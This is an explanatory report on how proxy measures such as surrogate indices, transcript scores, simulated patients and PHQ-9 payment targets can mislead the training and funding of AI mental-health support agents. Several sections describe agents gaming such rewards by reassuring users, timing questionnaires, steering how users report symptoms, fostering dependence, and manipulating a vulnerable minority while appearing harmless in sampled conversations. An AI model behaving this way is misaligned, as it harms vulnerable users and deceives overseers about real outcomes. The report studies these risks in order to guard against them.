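Surrogacy is the hardest criterion to satisfy, because everything the new version does for depression has to show up in the early measures. If it teaches sleep habits that start to help in the fourth week, and the first-week questions don't cover sleep, the index will leave out the benefit. Surrogacy can also fail because of unmeasured events, such as a new job that makes someone hopeful in the first week and less depressed by the sixth. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) analyses this weakness and proposes a modified method. A developer cannot check surrogacy with the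 two groups described above, because no one in either group has both a known version and a final score.

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job training programme at four sites in California. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and used the other three to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare payments related to later employment. With six quarters of early data, the index came close to the programme's real effect over nine years. Its standard error was also 35% smaller than with the long-term results themselves, because the index excludes variation unrelated to the early measures. Getting the same precision from real outcomes would take about 2.4 times as many people (1 / 0.65²). That difference would matter a lot to a developer who needs hundreds of completed questionnaires per version. But all four sites ran the same programme, whereas a new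 version of an agent is supposed to behave differently from the old one.

*Evaluating for the long term* (2026) describes a simpler method from industry, where companies often measure an experiment's effect after seven days. An "autosurrogate" estimates the later effect on a measure from the early effect on the same measure, possibly multiplied by a conversion factor. The Swedish trial of two AI therapies for social anxiety suggests how much this factor can vary. Between the end of treatment and a month later, the psychodynamic version's advantage over the waitlist grew from 5.3 to 7.9 points, a factor of 1.5, and the CBT version's grew from 2.2 to 6.2, a factor of 2.8. With groups of 34, these factors are very imprecise, but a developer who had learned the factor from one version would have had little reason to trust it for the other.

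Combining early measures by how well they predict the outcome, as a surrogate index does, can work better than maximizing one of them directly. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used revenue over 18 months as the outcome. After the first month, estimates from the surrogate index were indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue. Maximizing revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat the existing practice. But early revenue probably predicts later revenue much better than first-week answers predict a six-week PHQ-9 score.

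It is also unclear how early a useful prediction for depression is possible. *Predictive models for clinical decision making* reports that, in a 12-week internet treatment, patients' weekly reports did not give predictions clinicians could act on until treatment was almost half over. The paper's goal is to have them by the end of the third week, before patients lose interest. *Deep learning for the prediction of clinical outcomes in internet-delivered CBT* cites accuracies between 55% and 83% from earlier models, calculated in different ways. Such figures depend on how many patients improve. If 60% do, predicting improvement for everyone is 60% accurate.

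Even an accurate prediction can be a poor reward. With the correlation of 0.6 assumed earlier for Ash, a user's starting score alone would account for 36% of the variance in final scores. But the agent can't change the starting score, so this part of the prediction doesn't help choose between two replies.

### How training can break a good index

Athey and colleagues illustrate the danger with advertising. If past adverts were informative, people who clicked on them were more likely to buy, so clicks predicted sales. But a clickbait advert gets many clicks from people with no interest in the product, so an index based on clicks will overestimate its sales.

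An invented example shows how this could happen to a support agent. After a week, users rate how hopeful they feel from 0 to 10. In the old data, half of the users have resumed an activity they had given up, such as seeing friends. They all rate their hope at 7 and have a PHQ-9 score of 10 after six weeks. The other half have resumed nothing, rate their hope at 3 and end at 14. The index is therefore

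predicted PHQ-9 score = 17 − hope

and it fits the old data perfectly. The developer uses it as the reward. The agent learns to reassure people, which raises everyone's hope by 3 points, but some reassured users no longer see a need to do anything difficult.

| Per 100 users | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Resumed an activity | 50 (hope 7, final score 10) | 40 (hope 10, final score 10) |
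| Resumed nothing | 50 (hope 3, final score 14) | 60 (hope 6, final score 14) |
| Average hope | 5 | 7.6 |
| Average score the index predicts | 12 | 9.4 |
| Average real score | 12 | 12.4 |

The index shows a 2.6-point improvement, but the users are 0.4 points worse off. Prentice's criterion fails because the same hope rating now goes with a different outcome. For example, a new user with a hope rating of 6 has a predicted score of 11 but ends at 14.

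Athey and colleagues recommend using several early measures, since a treatment that inflates one may not affect the others. In the advertising example, they would add the time people spend on the seller's website. The developer here could add whether a user has resumed an activity. But in the old data, hope and activity always go together, so "17 − hope" fits exactly as well as "14, minus 4 for anyone who resumed an activity". No statistical method could determine from these users which measure should get the weight. Real measures overlap less, but the problem is the same. The developer needs outcomes from versions that changed one measure without the other to separate their effects.

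### Estimating outcomes from transcripts

The developer already has the conversations, which contain far more information than a few first-week questions. The best evidence that what people say in conversations relates to their symptoms comes from therapy with human therapists.

Ewbank, Cummins and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Association Between Psychotherapy Content and Clinical Outcomes Using Deep Learning*, studied patients in England who received CBT by instant messaging, which left a transcript of every session. Patients filled in the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 before each session. The researchers, who worked for the company Ieso Digital Health, trained a model to sort therapists' messages into 24 categories and applied it to the sessions of 14,899 patients. Patients whose sessions contained more "change methods", the techniques CBT uses to alter thoughts and behaviour, had higher odds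 of reliable improvement (odds ratio 1.11, 95% interval 1.06 to 1.17). Patients whose sessions contained more talk unrelated to therapy had lower odds (0.89, 0.85 to 0.92).

These associations are small. If half of patients would otherwise have improved, an odds ratio of 1.11 raises the share to 52.6%. They also may not be causal. Therapists can use more techniques with a patient who arrives on time, has done the homework and isn't in crisis, and such a patient may already be recovering. An agent rewarded for the number of change methods could cram exercises into every conversation, even when the user needed to talk about a bereavement.

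*Artificial intelligence-based psychotherapy*, a review, reports that Ewbank's team also found that patients' written statements of desire or commitment to change were associated with higher odds of improvement. The mood classifier that Kim and colleagues used scored one such message lower than a perfunctory "Thank you". A reward based on transcripts could therefore be better than a mood proxy if it credited statements associated with improvement.

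A much larger study, *Mental Health Counseling From Conversational Content With Transformer-Based Machine Learning* (Imel, Tanana and colleagues, 2024), gives reason for caution. It analysed more than 20 million messages between 166,644 clients and 4,973 human therapists on the counselling app Talkspace, using the therapists' techniques and the topics of conversation to predict three outcomes. The multiple R below is the correlation between each outcome and the best weighted combination of these features.

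| Outcome | Multiple R | Share of differences accounted for (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with treatment | 0.46 | 21% |
| Number of weeks in counselling | 0.43 | 18% |
| Change in PHQ-8 score | 0.13 | 1.7% |

The content of the conversations accounted for about 12 times as much of the variation in satisfaction as in symptom change. Part of the gap comes from measurement error, which is large in a change score. With the figures used earlier for the PHQ-9 (a measurement error of 3.4 points in a change score and a standard deviation of 5 points), correcting for this error would raise 0.13 to about 0.18, which is still only 3% of the variation. Categories of content are also a crude summary, and a model that reads the full text might find more. But a developer who trains a model to judge transcripts will find it much easier to predict satisfaction than recovery.

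Ewbank and colleagues emphasized techniques, while Imel and colleagues found better outcomes with more supportive counselling. Imel and colleagues studied Talkspace clients, who exchanged messages with their therapists over days, whereas the clients in Ewbank and colleagues' study had live CBT sessions. An agent trained on a reward derived from one service could therefore learn the wrong habits for another.

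A language model can also estimate the questionnaire score directly. Tieleman and colleagues trained one on conversations with Ash, but its estimates were only about a point closer to the actual scores than always guessing the average. Averaging over many users cancels random errors but not systematic ones, and training the agent can create systematic ones. For example, if a new version of an agent steers users away from talking about sleep, its transcripts will contain fewer complaints about sleep, so the estimated scores will probably fall even if users sleep as badly as before.

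### Working alliance from similar wording

Baihan Lin and colleagues have inferred the working alliance from transcripts and used it as a reward. Their system is meant to suggest topics to human therapists during a session. In Lin, Cecchi and Bouneffouf (2023), in *Psychotherapy AI Companion with Reinforcement Learning Recommendations and Interpretable Policy Dynamics*, the method has three steps:

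1. A program converts each turn of the conversation, and each of the 36 items of the full Working Alliance Inventory, into a list of numbers (a vector) that represents its content.
2. It calculates the cosine similarity between the turn and each item, which is a · b / (|a| × |b|) for two vectors a and b. The result is close to 1 when they point in nearly the same direction.
3. It adds up the 36 similarities, with the sign each item has in the questionnaire's scoring key, to get scores for tasks, bond and goals. One of these scores then serves as the reward for choosing the next topic.

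Clients don't rate anything in this method, and similar wording is weak evidence of agreement. "We never agree on what I should work on" shares most of its content with the item "We agree on what is important for me to work on", so a method that compares wording could give a complaint a high score. *Deep Annotation of Therapeutic Working Alliance in Psychotherapy* (2022), which introduced the method, leaves further validation against human ratings to later work but already suggests training chatbots with it. *SupervisorBot* (2022), an earlier version of the topic recommender, calls the inferred scores "predictive of the therapeutic outcomes". Clients' own ratings do predict outcomes, with a correlation of 0.278. If the inferred scores correlated at 0.5 with clients' ratings, and were related to outcomes only through those ratings, their correlation with outcomes would be 0.5 × 0.278 ≈ 0.14.

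Lin and colleagues trained their system on more than 950 transcribed sessions with patients who had anxiety, depression, schizophrenia or suicidal thoughts. They tried three learning algorithms with three rewards on each of the four groups and on all of them together, for 45 combinations. They measured how often the recommended topic matched what the therapist talked about next. The best combination matched 64% of the time. With seven topics, random guessing would match about 14% of the time, and 38 of the 45 combinations did worse than that. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

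Even a perfect match would show only that the system had learned to imitate these therapists, not that its recommendations help. A system that improved on the therapists would sometimes have to disagree with them. The experiment did not measure any patient's symptoms.

The choice of reward also changed the advice. For depression, one algorithm tended to move from anger, fear and sadness to the topic of play when the reward was the task score, but stayed with the painful feelings when the reward was the goal score. These policies matched the therapists in 0.1% of turns or fewer, so they aren't evidence of what good therapy looks like, but they show that training on two parts of the same questionnaire can produce opposite advice.

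### Simulated patients who fill in the PHQ-9

A language model that plays a patient can complete a questionnaire in seconds, as often as the developer likes and without risk to a real person. The most careful use of this idea so far has been to test an agent before real patients use it.

In *Combining Artificial Users and Psychotherapist Assessment*, Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2025) tested Cady, a German chatbot for young people with depression. They started from five short case descriptions used to train psychotherapists and varied traits such as severity, openness to suggestions and attitude towards chatbots, which gave 2,112 possible artificial users. Each artificial user filled in the PHQ-9, and they kept only those whose score matched the assigned severity. This confirms that the model playing these users can answer the questionnaire as a severely depressed person might. It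 doesn't show that the scores would change as a real patient's do, because the artificial users did not complete the PHQ-9 again after talking to the chatbot.

The researchers drew 48 of these users and had each go through one session of behavioural activation, a treatment that helps people plan meaningful activities. GPT-4o played both the chatbot and the users. Ten psychotherapists, two of them licensed and eight still in clinical training, then rated the conversations on scales from 1 to 7:

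| What they rated | Average |
|---|---|
| How realistic the artificial user was | 3.75 |
| How easy the user was to work with | 5.77 |
| Overall quality of the chatbot's session | 4.94 |

The therapists found the problems and background stories fairly realistic. Their main complaint was that the users were "too willing to accept suggestions". One said real patients usually begin by insisting that nothing appeals to them. Users with a negative attitude towards chatbots seemed more realistic than those with a positive one (4.16 against 3.30).

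The method worked for finding faults. The therapists noticed that the chatbot had accepted food as a reward, skipped the discussion of obstacles in three conversations, and suggested an evening nap to someone who might then have stayed in bed. The researchers used such comments to revise the chatbot's instructions. Faults that appear with a cooperative artificial user may well appear with real users too.

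Compliant users are a much bigger problem if their scores become the reward. In an invented example, an agent can suggest ambitious plans, which lower the PHQ-9 score by 5 points if a person carries them out, or modest ones, which lower it by 4. Simulated patients carry out 90% of either kind. Real patients carry out 40% of the ambitious plans and 60% of the modest ones.

| | Average benefit in simulation | Average benefit for real patients |
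|---|---|---|
| Ambitious plans | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 points | 0.4 × 5 = 2.0 points |
| Modest plans | 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 points | 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 points |

If a simulated Dana agrees to go to Saturday's dinner, the program treats her as if she had gone. Training in the simulation would therefore select ambitious plans, which help real patients less.

Another difficulty is that the PHQ-9 covers symptoms over the previous two weeks. When a simulated patient fills it in right after a conversation, the model has to invent the two weeks that would have followed. The score is a forecast of how such a person might fare. It may be accurate, since language models are trained on a great deal of text about depression, but it adds no observation of a patient.

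*TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026) rewards the agent for skill rather than for how simulated patients say they feel. After a ten-turn session, a language model rates the agent on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which supervisors use to assess CBT therapists, and subtracts a penalty for unsafe behaviour, such as ignoring a crisis. Clinicians who did not know which model they were rating scored a small open model's average skill at 0.10 before training and 0.60 after, on a scale from 0 to 1. The rate of safety violations they found fell from 0.38 to 0.20.

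However, the gains are in rated skill, not in patients' symptoms, and Huang and colleagues leave real-world outcomes to future work. The automatic judge's ratings correlated at 0.56 with the clinicians'. The reward also omits two of the scale's 11 skills, guided discovery and the application of CBT techniques, because human raters did not agree well enough on them. Setting homework remained the weakest skill after training, at 0.27, and no week passes in which a simulated patient could do the homework.

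Neither Kuhlmeier and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues tested whether a simulated change in PHQ-9 score predicts a real one. A developer could test this on pairs of agent versions already compared in randomized trials with real users. Simulated patients would talk to both versions in each pair, and the developer would check whether their scores favoured the version that had helped real users more. A simulation with no predictive value would favour the better version in a single pair half the time, but in all of five pairs only about 3% of the time. Until a simulation has passed such a test, a developer can use a simulated drop in PHQ-9 score as a reason to test a version on people, but not to conclude that the version helps them.

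### Checking a stand-in against real scores

Athey and colleagues note that surrogacy can be tested when the early measures, treatment and final outcome are all known for the same people. Developers of support agents can collect all three. The following procedure works for first-week questions, transcripts and simulated patients.

1. Fit the stand-in to real six-week scores from several versions of the agent, and hold out all the users of one other version. Predicting their scores is a harder and more relevant test than predicting those of randomly chosen users, who talked to the same versions as everyone else.
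2. Decide in advance how large an error is acceptable.
3. Train a new version with the stand-in as the reward, but only for a limited number of updates.
4. Randomly assign new users to the old or the new version. Collect their real PHQ-9 scores after six weeks, including scores from a sample of those who stopped using the agent.
5. Compare the difference the stand-in predicted between the versions with the real one. Then take users with the same predicted score and check whether their real scores differ by version. If they do, Prentice's criterion has failed.
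6. Release the new version only if the real scores support it, and refit the stand-in before training resumes.

If 400 users of each version return the questionnaire and scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, the 95% interval for the real difference extends about 0.7 points either way (1.96 × 5 × √(2/400)). A comparison of this size would easily reveal the error in the index based on hope, which predicted an improvement of 2.6 points when users were 0.4 points worse off. It could not distinguish a real gain of 0.5 points from a predicted gain of 1. Detecting a stand-in that regularly overstates gains by 0.5 points would take several comparisons. Averaging the errors from four of them halves the interval to about 0.35 points either way.

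If the developer refitted the index using only the new version's users, it would become "20 − hope". Its predictions would be accurate again, but the agent would still get the same reward for each point of hope, so it would go on reassuring people. In this example, the developer can solve the problem by pooling the users of both versions and including activity as a second measure. People who resumed an activity ended at 10 whether their hope was 7 or 10, and the others ended at 14 whether it was 3 or 6. The refitted index therefore gives hope no weight, and the next round of training rewards the agent only when users report having resumed an activity. The agent may then learn to get people to report activities they have not resumed, so the developer has to repeat the comparison with real scores after that round too.

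## How scores are distorted when payment or training depends on them

Some health services already pay for improvements in PHQ-9 and GAD-7 scores, or set targets for them. These payments work much like rewards in training, because they encourage organizations to do more of whatever improves the scores, including things that don't help patients. Experience with these services gives some idea of what an agent trained on the same scores might learn.

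### How ACCESS pays for lower scores

Medicare is the public health insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over and for some younger people with disabilities. In July 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began ACCESS, a ten-year test of paying for results in technology-supported care. One of its four tracks covers depression and anxiety.

CMS had accepted 160 organizations into Medicare's ACCESS model by September (Payerchin, 2026, *New Medicare ACCESS model aims to reward results, not volume*). One is Slingshot AI, which makes Ash (TechTarget, *CMS taps Verily, Noom, 150+ others to participate in ACCESS model*). Limbic advertises an AI-led service under ACCESS, supervised by clinicians (*Close your behavioral health gap. At no cost to your ACO*). Makers of support agents may therefore soon earn money when their users' PHQ-9 scores fall.

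CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* sets the terms until the end of 2027. Patients can enter the first year of care if they score at least 10 on either the PHQ-9 or the GAD-7. A score that starts at 10 or more must fall by 5 points on the PHQ-9 or 4 on the GAD-7, while a score that starts below 10 only has to be below 10 at the end. A patient counts as a success only if both scores meet their targets and the organization submits every required questionnaire on time.

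| First PHQ-9 score | Final score | Target met? |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 12 | Yes |
| 22 | 17 | Yes, though depression is still moderately severe |
| 12 | 8 | No, though the score is now below 10 |
| 6 (patient entered because of anxiety) | 9 | Yes, though depression is worse |

The drop in Dana's score from 17 to 12 would meet the depression target even if her thoughts of death had become more frequent, because the target uses only the total score. However, CMS does exclude people who have suicidal thoughts at the start.

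The maximum payment is $180 per patient for the first year and $90 for a follow-on year. Medicare pays 80% of this, or $144 in the first year, and the patient owes the rest unless the organization waives it. CMS pays half of Medicare's share in monthly instalments and withholds the other half until the year is over. An organization gets the full amount if at least 50% of its patients are successes. Below that, CMS's *Financial Structure and Clinical Performance Webinar* (2026) gives the formula

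share of full payment = success rate / 50%

An organization with a 40% success rate earns 80% of the full amount. A second adjustment can reduce the payment if too many patients receive similar services elsewhere.

For an organization with 100 first-year patients, Medicare's full share is $14,400. Just below the threshold, each additional success is worth 2% of that, or $288. After the 50th success, further ones add no payment. An organization with 49 successes has a strong reason to look for one more patient whose score has fallen by 4 points and might fall by 5, and little financial reason to spend time on someone far from the target. CMS also plans to publish each organization's results, adjusted for how ill its patients were, which gives good services some reason to go beyond 50%.

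No organization can have final results yet. CMS accepts final depression and anxiety scores no earlier than 180 days before the end of a patient's year, so even patients who enrolled on the first day cannot have final scores before January 2027.

The ACCESS programme has already drawn criticism. In *‘The economics just don’t work’*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, Anh Kremer of Sagent Behavioral Health argues that the payments are too low to make the model viable. Low payments also favour services that need little clinician time, which may increase reliance on support agents. The psychiatrist Robert Trestman, interviewed in Rebernik's *Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services to Launch Landmark ACCESS Program*, objects that the programme "skips over the validation stage" and makes patients test unproven technology, usually without their knowledge.

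### What a useless service could earn

Trestman also points out that depression can resolve on its own in many patients within the programme's treatment period. ACCESS bases payment on the number of patients who improve, including those who would have improved anyway.

Suppose 100 patients have a PHQ-9 score of at least 10, and half of them would recover within a year without treatment. If recovery means a final score below 5, each of these 50 patients improves by at least 6 points and meets the depression target. A service with no effect at all would earn the following:

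| Assumptions | Successes | Share of full payment |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 return the questionnaires and meet the anxiety target | 50 | 100% |
| A fifth of them don't return the final questionnaires | 40 | 80% |
| In addition, a quarter of those who do return them miss the anxiety target | 30 | 60% |

The example leaves out patients who improve by 5 points without recovering, so a useless service could earn more than this. Regression to the mean would also add successes, because people must have a high score to enter.

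Half may be too high for Medicare patients, though. Many have chronic illnesses or pain, which can prolong depression and keep the scores for tiredness, sleep and appetite high after their mood has lifted. Some have been depressed for years, and long episodes are less likely to end soon. Others take an antidepressant that has not worked well enough, so studies of untreated people may not apply to them. On the other hand, patients enrol voluntarily, and many may do so during an unusually bad month. Some will also start a new antidepressant from their own doctor during the year, and any improvement it brings would count as a success for the ACCESS organization.

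CMS can measure the benefit better than the payment formula does. In the first year, it randomly assigns about one in ten eligible applicants to a control group, who keep their usual Medicare services. If 55% of patients in ACCESS and 45% of the control group improved enough, the programme would have helped about 10 in every 100 patients. But CMS uses the control group to evaluate ACCESS as a whole, not to work out what each organization earns.

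### The dispute over England's recovery target

England has had a similar target for longer. NHS Talking Therapies (called Improving Access to Psychological Therapies, or IAPT, until 2023) offers mostly short courses of therapy for depression and anxiety. Patients fill in the PHQ-9 and an anxiety questionnaire, often the GAD-7, at every session. They count as recovered if at least one score was at or above its cut-off at the start (10 on the PHQ-9, 8 on the GAD-7) and both are below at the end. The national target has been for 50% of patients who finish treatment to recover.

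Under this rule, recovery depends on whether scores fall below the cut-offs, regardless of how much they improve. Someone who starts with a PHQ-9 score of 10 and a low anxiety score counts as recovered after a one-point drop in the PHQ-9, but someone whose PHQ-9 score falls from 24 to 12 does not. A service can raise its rate by treating milder cases, or by ending treatment as soon as both scores are below their cut-offs. The rate also excludes people who had fewer than two treatment sessions, including those who gave up after the first.

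In *Realizing the Mass Public Benefit of Evidence-Based Psychological Therapies* (2018), the psychologist David Clark, a founder of the Improving Access to Psychological Therapies (IAPT) programme, reports that around half of treated patients recovered and about two-thirds improved substantially. By contrast, Michael Scott, a psychologist who assesses people for the courts, interviewed 90 people who had been through the programme and judged that fewer than one in ten had fully recovered. He reports this in *Improving Access to Psychological Therapies (IAPT) – The Need for Radical Reform* (2018).

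Scott's figure is a poor estimate for the whole programme. He saw people involved in personal injury cases, who may have been more severely affected than most patients, and some had a financial interest in still being ill. He also used a diagnostic interview, which is a stricter test than a questionnaire score. But his objection to the official figure has some merit, because therapists collect the scores used to judge their own service, and patients may not want to disappoint someone who has been kind to them.

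The best reply to the charge of gaming is that services have little choice about whose scores they report. Patients answer the questionnaires at every session, so even those who stop coming without notice have a final score. According to Clark, 98.5% of treated patients have outcome data. England also publishes results for each area. Using these figures, *Transparency about the outcomes of mental health services (IAPT approach)* (Clark, Canvin and colleagues, 2018) found better outcomes where patients waited less and had more sessions. This pattern is easier to explain if the scores partly reflect the quality of care than if they reflect only manipulation.

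Neither argument shows that the individual answers are accurate. *Improving Access to Psychological Therapies (IAPT) in the United Kingdom* (Wakefield, Kellett and colleagues, 2021) pooled studies of the programme and found that patients' depression and anxiety scores fell by almost 0.9 standard deviations during treatment. Their ability to work and socialize improved by only about 0.55 standard deviations. Functioning may recover more slowly than mood, or the symptom scores may overstate the improvement. There was no untreated comparison group, so some of both changes would have happened anyway.

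A more direct test would examine the distribution of final scores. If therapists or patients adjust answers to bring scores below the cutoff, unusually many scores should be 9 and unusually few should be 10. In ACCESS, the equivalent sign would be unusually many drops of exactly 5 points. England has since added a target for reliable recovery, which also requires a change larger than measurement error. This removes the reward for a one-point improvement, but not the reward for treating people who would have recovered anyway.

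### How an agent could lower scores without recovery

Training strengthens any habit that leads to better scores, so an agent doesn't need to intend any of this.

| Route to a better score | In human services | In AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting who enters or answers | Documented in payment schemes for physical health | Inferred |
| Choosing when to measure | Inferred from the ACCESS rules | Inferred |
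| Changing how people interpret or report symptoms | Disputed in England | Documented for simulated users' ratings, inferred for the PHQ-9 |
| Bringing relief that increases reliance | Not examined here | Heavy use and dependence go together, but the cause is inferred |

**Selection.** *Implementing Multistate Behavioral Health Pay for Performance Initiatives in Medicaid Managed Care* notes that researchers have demonstrated selection of both providers and patients in payment schemes for physical health. For example, hospitals that joined one voluntary Medicare scheme were larger on average and had more access to specialists.

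ACCESS removes an incentive to avoid severely depressed patients, because its target depends on the starting score and they don't have to get below 10. But a fixed drop of 5 points creates an incentive to recruit people with high scores, which fall further. With the figures used earlier for Ash, users who start at 22 should improve by 6.5 points on average and those who start at 11 by 3.5. Given the spread around those averages, about 62% of the first group would improve by at least 5 points, but only 38% of the second. Leaving the anxiety target aside, a company could go from 76% of the full payment to 100% by recruiting people with higher scores, without changing its agent.

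Selection can also happen after people enrol, when some leave or stop responding. ACCESS guards against this by counting those patients as failures, even if they had recovered. Training an agent with the same rule would reward it for keeping people in contact until the final questionnaire, which is a step towards rewarding reliance on the agent.

An ACCESS organization can choose when to submit a patient's final PHQ-9 score, from about six months after enrolment to two months after the year ends. If the patient gets worse after an early success, CMS still counts the success. For someone whose depression hasn't changed, measurement error alone gives about a 7% chance of scoring at least 5 points lower on one retest. If the organization retests the patient up to four times and submits the first score that meets the target, the chance rises to about 19%. Real ups and downs in the patient's mood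 would raise it further. CMS collects later scores for monitoring, so it could notice an organization whose patients often relapse soon after their final score.

An agent that decides when to show the questionnaire could learn to get better scores by asking after a cheerful conversation and waiting when the user has had a bad day. Fixed dates prevent this, as long as reminders don't depend on how the user seems to be doing.

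An agent has hundreds of chances to influence how a user reports her symptoms. It can call exhaustion "normal tiredness" or tell her every evening how far she has come. When the PHQ-9 asks how often tiredness has bothered her, she may then answer "several days" instead of "more than half the days", although she is as tired as before. Each such answer lowers her score by one point, and five are enough to meet the ACCESS target.

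The closest experimental evidence comes from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, which trained agents on ratings from simulated users. The agents learned to manipulate users who responded well to it. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, agents could learn to identify and manipulate them while behaving acceptably with everyone else. The experiment did not use the PHQ-9, and a rating of a reply is easier to influence than a questionnaire completed weeks later. Still, the experiment shows that an agent can look harmless in a random sample of conversations while manipulating a minority of users.

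Manipulation is hard to distinguish from therapy here because cognitive behavioral therapy also changes how people interpret their experiences. A user who learns that one bad morning doesn't ruin a week may truthfully report fewer bad days. A real change, unlike a change only in the wording of her answers, should also appear in things the agent did not discuss with her, such as how often she goes to work or what her sister notices.

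### Why depression can fall while dependence grows

None of the nine PHQ-9 items measures contact with other people or reliance on the agent. Suppose Dana starts talking to her support agent every night until she falls asleep. She sleeps better, feels less like a failure and looks forward to the conversations. Her score falls from 17 to 9, and her answers are truthful. Over the same months, she stops seeing the two friends she used to see every week because the agent is easier company, and she doesn't sleep when the app is down for a weekend.

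| | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 score | 17 | 9 |
| Evenings with friends per week | 2 | 0 |
| Nights per week on which she needs the agent to fall asleep | 0 | 7 |

ACCESS and a reward based on the PHQ-9 would both count Dana's depression score as a success, and training on that reward would reinforce whatever the agent did to keep her talking at night. The PHQ-9 ends with an unscored question about difficulty getting along with people, but Dana would report no difficulty with people she no longer sees.

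Relying on something that helps can be harmless. Many people take an antidepressant for years or see a therapist every week, and stopping either can bring symptoms back. But an agent might relieve a user's loneliness just enough that she stops looking for company, or soothe a fear so reliably that she never faces it. A developer needs to know what the agent has replaced in the user's life and what happens when she stops using it.

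The social questions in WHODAS would detect part of this. CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions* lists WHODAS submission among the measures for the depression and anxiety track, but the payment document makes it optional until the end of 2027. Even if it were required, WHODAS has no question about whether someone could manage without the agent.

### What studies of dependence have measured

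Researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab used four measures that could reveal such a pattern. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 981 adults to different ways of using ChatGPT for four weeks. They measured:

- loneliness, such as how often people feel left out or lack company
- socialization, meaning how much contact and support people have from family and friends
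- emotional dependence, such as distress at being separated from the chatbot
- problematic use, such as failed attempts to cut down or use that interferes with other activities

The trial had nine groups, one for each combination of three chatbot modes (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and three kinds of conversation (set personal topics, set impersonal topics or whatever participants liked). Everyone was asked to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day.

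Voice chat at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but the advantage shrank among people who used the chatbot a lot. Personal conversations were associated with slightmore loneliness than open-ended ones, but with less emotional dependence. A developer who measured only loneliness or only dependence would have reached the wrong conclusion about which conversations are safer. Among heavy users, impersonal topics were associated with more dependence.

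The clearest pattern was that people who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent, more prone to problematic use and less sociable, across all conversation types and modes. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have used it more. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether ordinary use makes people lonelier than they would otherwise have been. Participants were general users rather than patients, and the researchers did not test whether their PHQ-9 scores fell as dependence grew, so Dana's combination of a lower score and greater dependence is still an inference.

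The later trial by Kirk and colleagues is more relevant to this concern because it randomized how warm the AI was. Participants showed signs of continuing to want the warm versions, even though they had not measurably improved participants' psychological health. This is evidence that attachment can grow without recovery, though it doesn't show that the attachment did any harm.

All these questionnaires can miss dependence on the agent, because a user who has become dependent may not see it as a problem. It helps to ask about concrete events, such as how many evenings she spent with someone in the past fortnight or whether she cancelled plans so she could talk to the agent. App logs can show how often she uses it after midnight. Time with other people is a poor target on its own, since two hours with a hostile relative would count as improvement.

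### Safeguards and their limits

Someone other than the developer should send the questionnaires and store the answers. In ACCESS, the organizations being paid collect the scores themselves. They may not change the wording or preselect an answer, and CMS can audit the records and recover payments. An audit can confirm that a patient clicked "several days", but neither an audit nor independent collection can show whether an agent persuaded her beforehand that this was the right answer.

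**Hidden outcome measures.** Hiding the choice of questionnaire from the agent gives it less opportunity to prepare users for particular questions. This is difficult with the PHQ-9, because its nine items appear many times in language models' training data and users may mention the form. A developer can instead keep some measures out of training and vary which users receive them. These measures become less reliable when the developer also uses them to choose between versions of the agent. If a developer compares ten equally good versions, each with 400 completed PHQ-9 forms and a standard deviation of 5, the one with the best score will look about 0.4 points better than the average by chance. The developer then needs scores from new users to estimate how good the chosen version is.

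The most direct test of whether users rely on the agent is to end access for a randomly chosen half of them and compare the two groups a month later. If those without the agent sleep worse, feel lonelier and have not gone back to their friends, the agent was probably improving their scores only while they used it, rather than helping them recover. But the same result could mean that a useful treatment ended too early, just as symptoms can return when someone stops an antidepressant. Measuring how people spent their time while they still had access would help to distinguish these explanations.

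Withdrawing access to the agent can also hurt people. Clinicians should decide who can safely take part, reduce access gradually and offer other support. Some users will switch to a general chatbot, so researchers also have to ask about chatbot use.

A concurrent control group accounts for improvements that would have happened anyway, but not for biased reporting. It may also require more people than a single organization has. If 1,000 people apply to an organization and 10% go into the control group, the 95% interval for the difference in success rates is about 10 percentage points either way, even if everyone completes the questionnaires. An equal split would narrow this to about 6 points. Paying each ACCESS organization for its advantage over its own control group would be fairer in principle, but for small organizations the payment would depend largely on chance. Pooling organizations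 that use the same agent would make this approach more practical.

A developer who trains an agent on the PHQ-9 should evaluate it with a different measure. The GAD-7 is a poor choice, because an agent that teaches users to play down their symptoms will lower both scores. ACCESS requires both scales, which protects against an agent that relieves depression at the expense of anxiety, but not against underreported symptoms. A blinded interview is a better check, as is a report from a relative if the user agrees.

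ACCESS also asks patients a single question at the end of the year about whether they are better or worse than when treatment started. The answer doesn't affect payment, so organizations have less reason to influence it. CMS plans to use it to check whether its point targets match what patients notice. If many patients whose PHQ-9 fell by 5 points said they were no better, CMS would have a reason to change the target. But someone like Dana would probably say she was much better, so the problem would show up only in her answers to questions about her friends and her nights without the agent.
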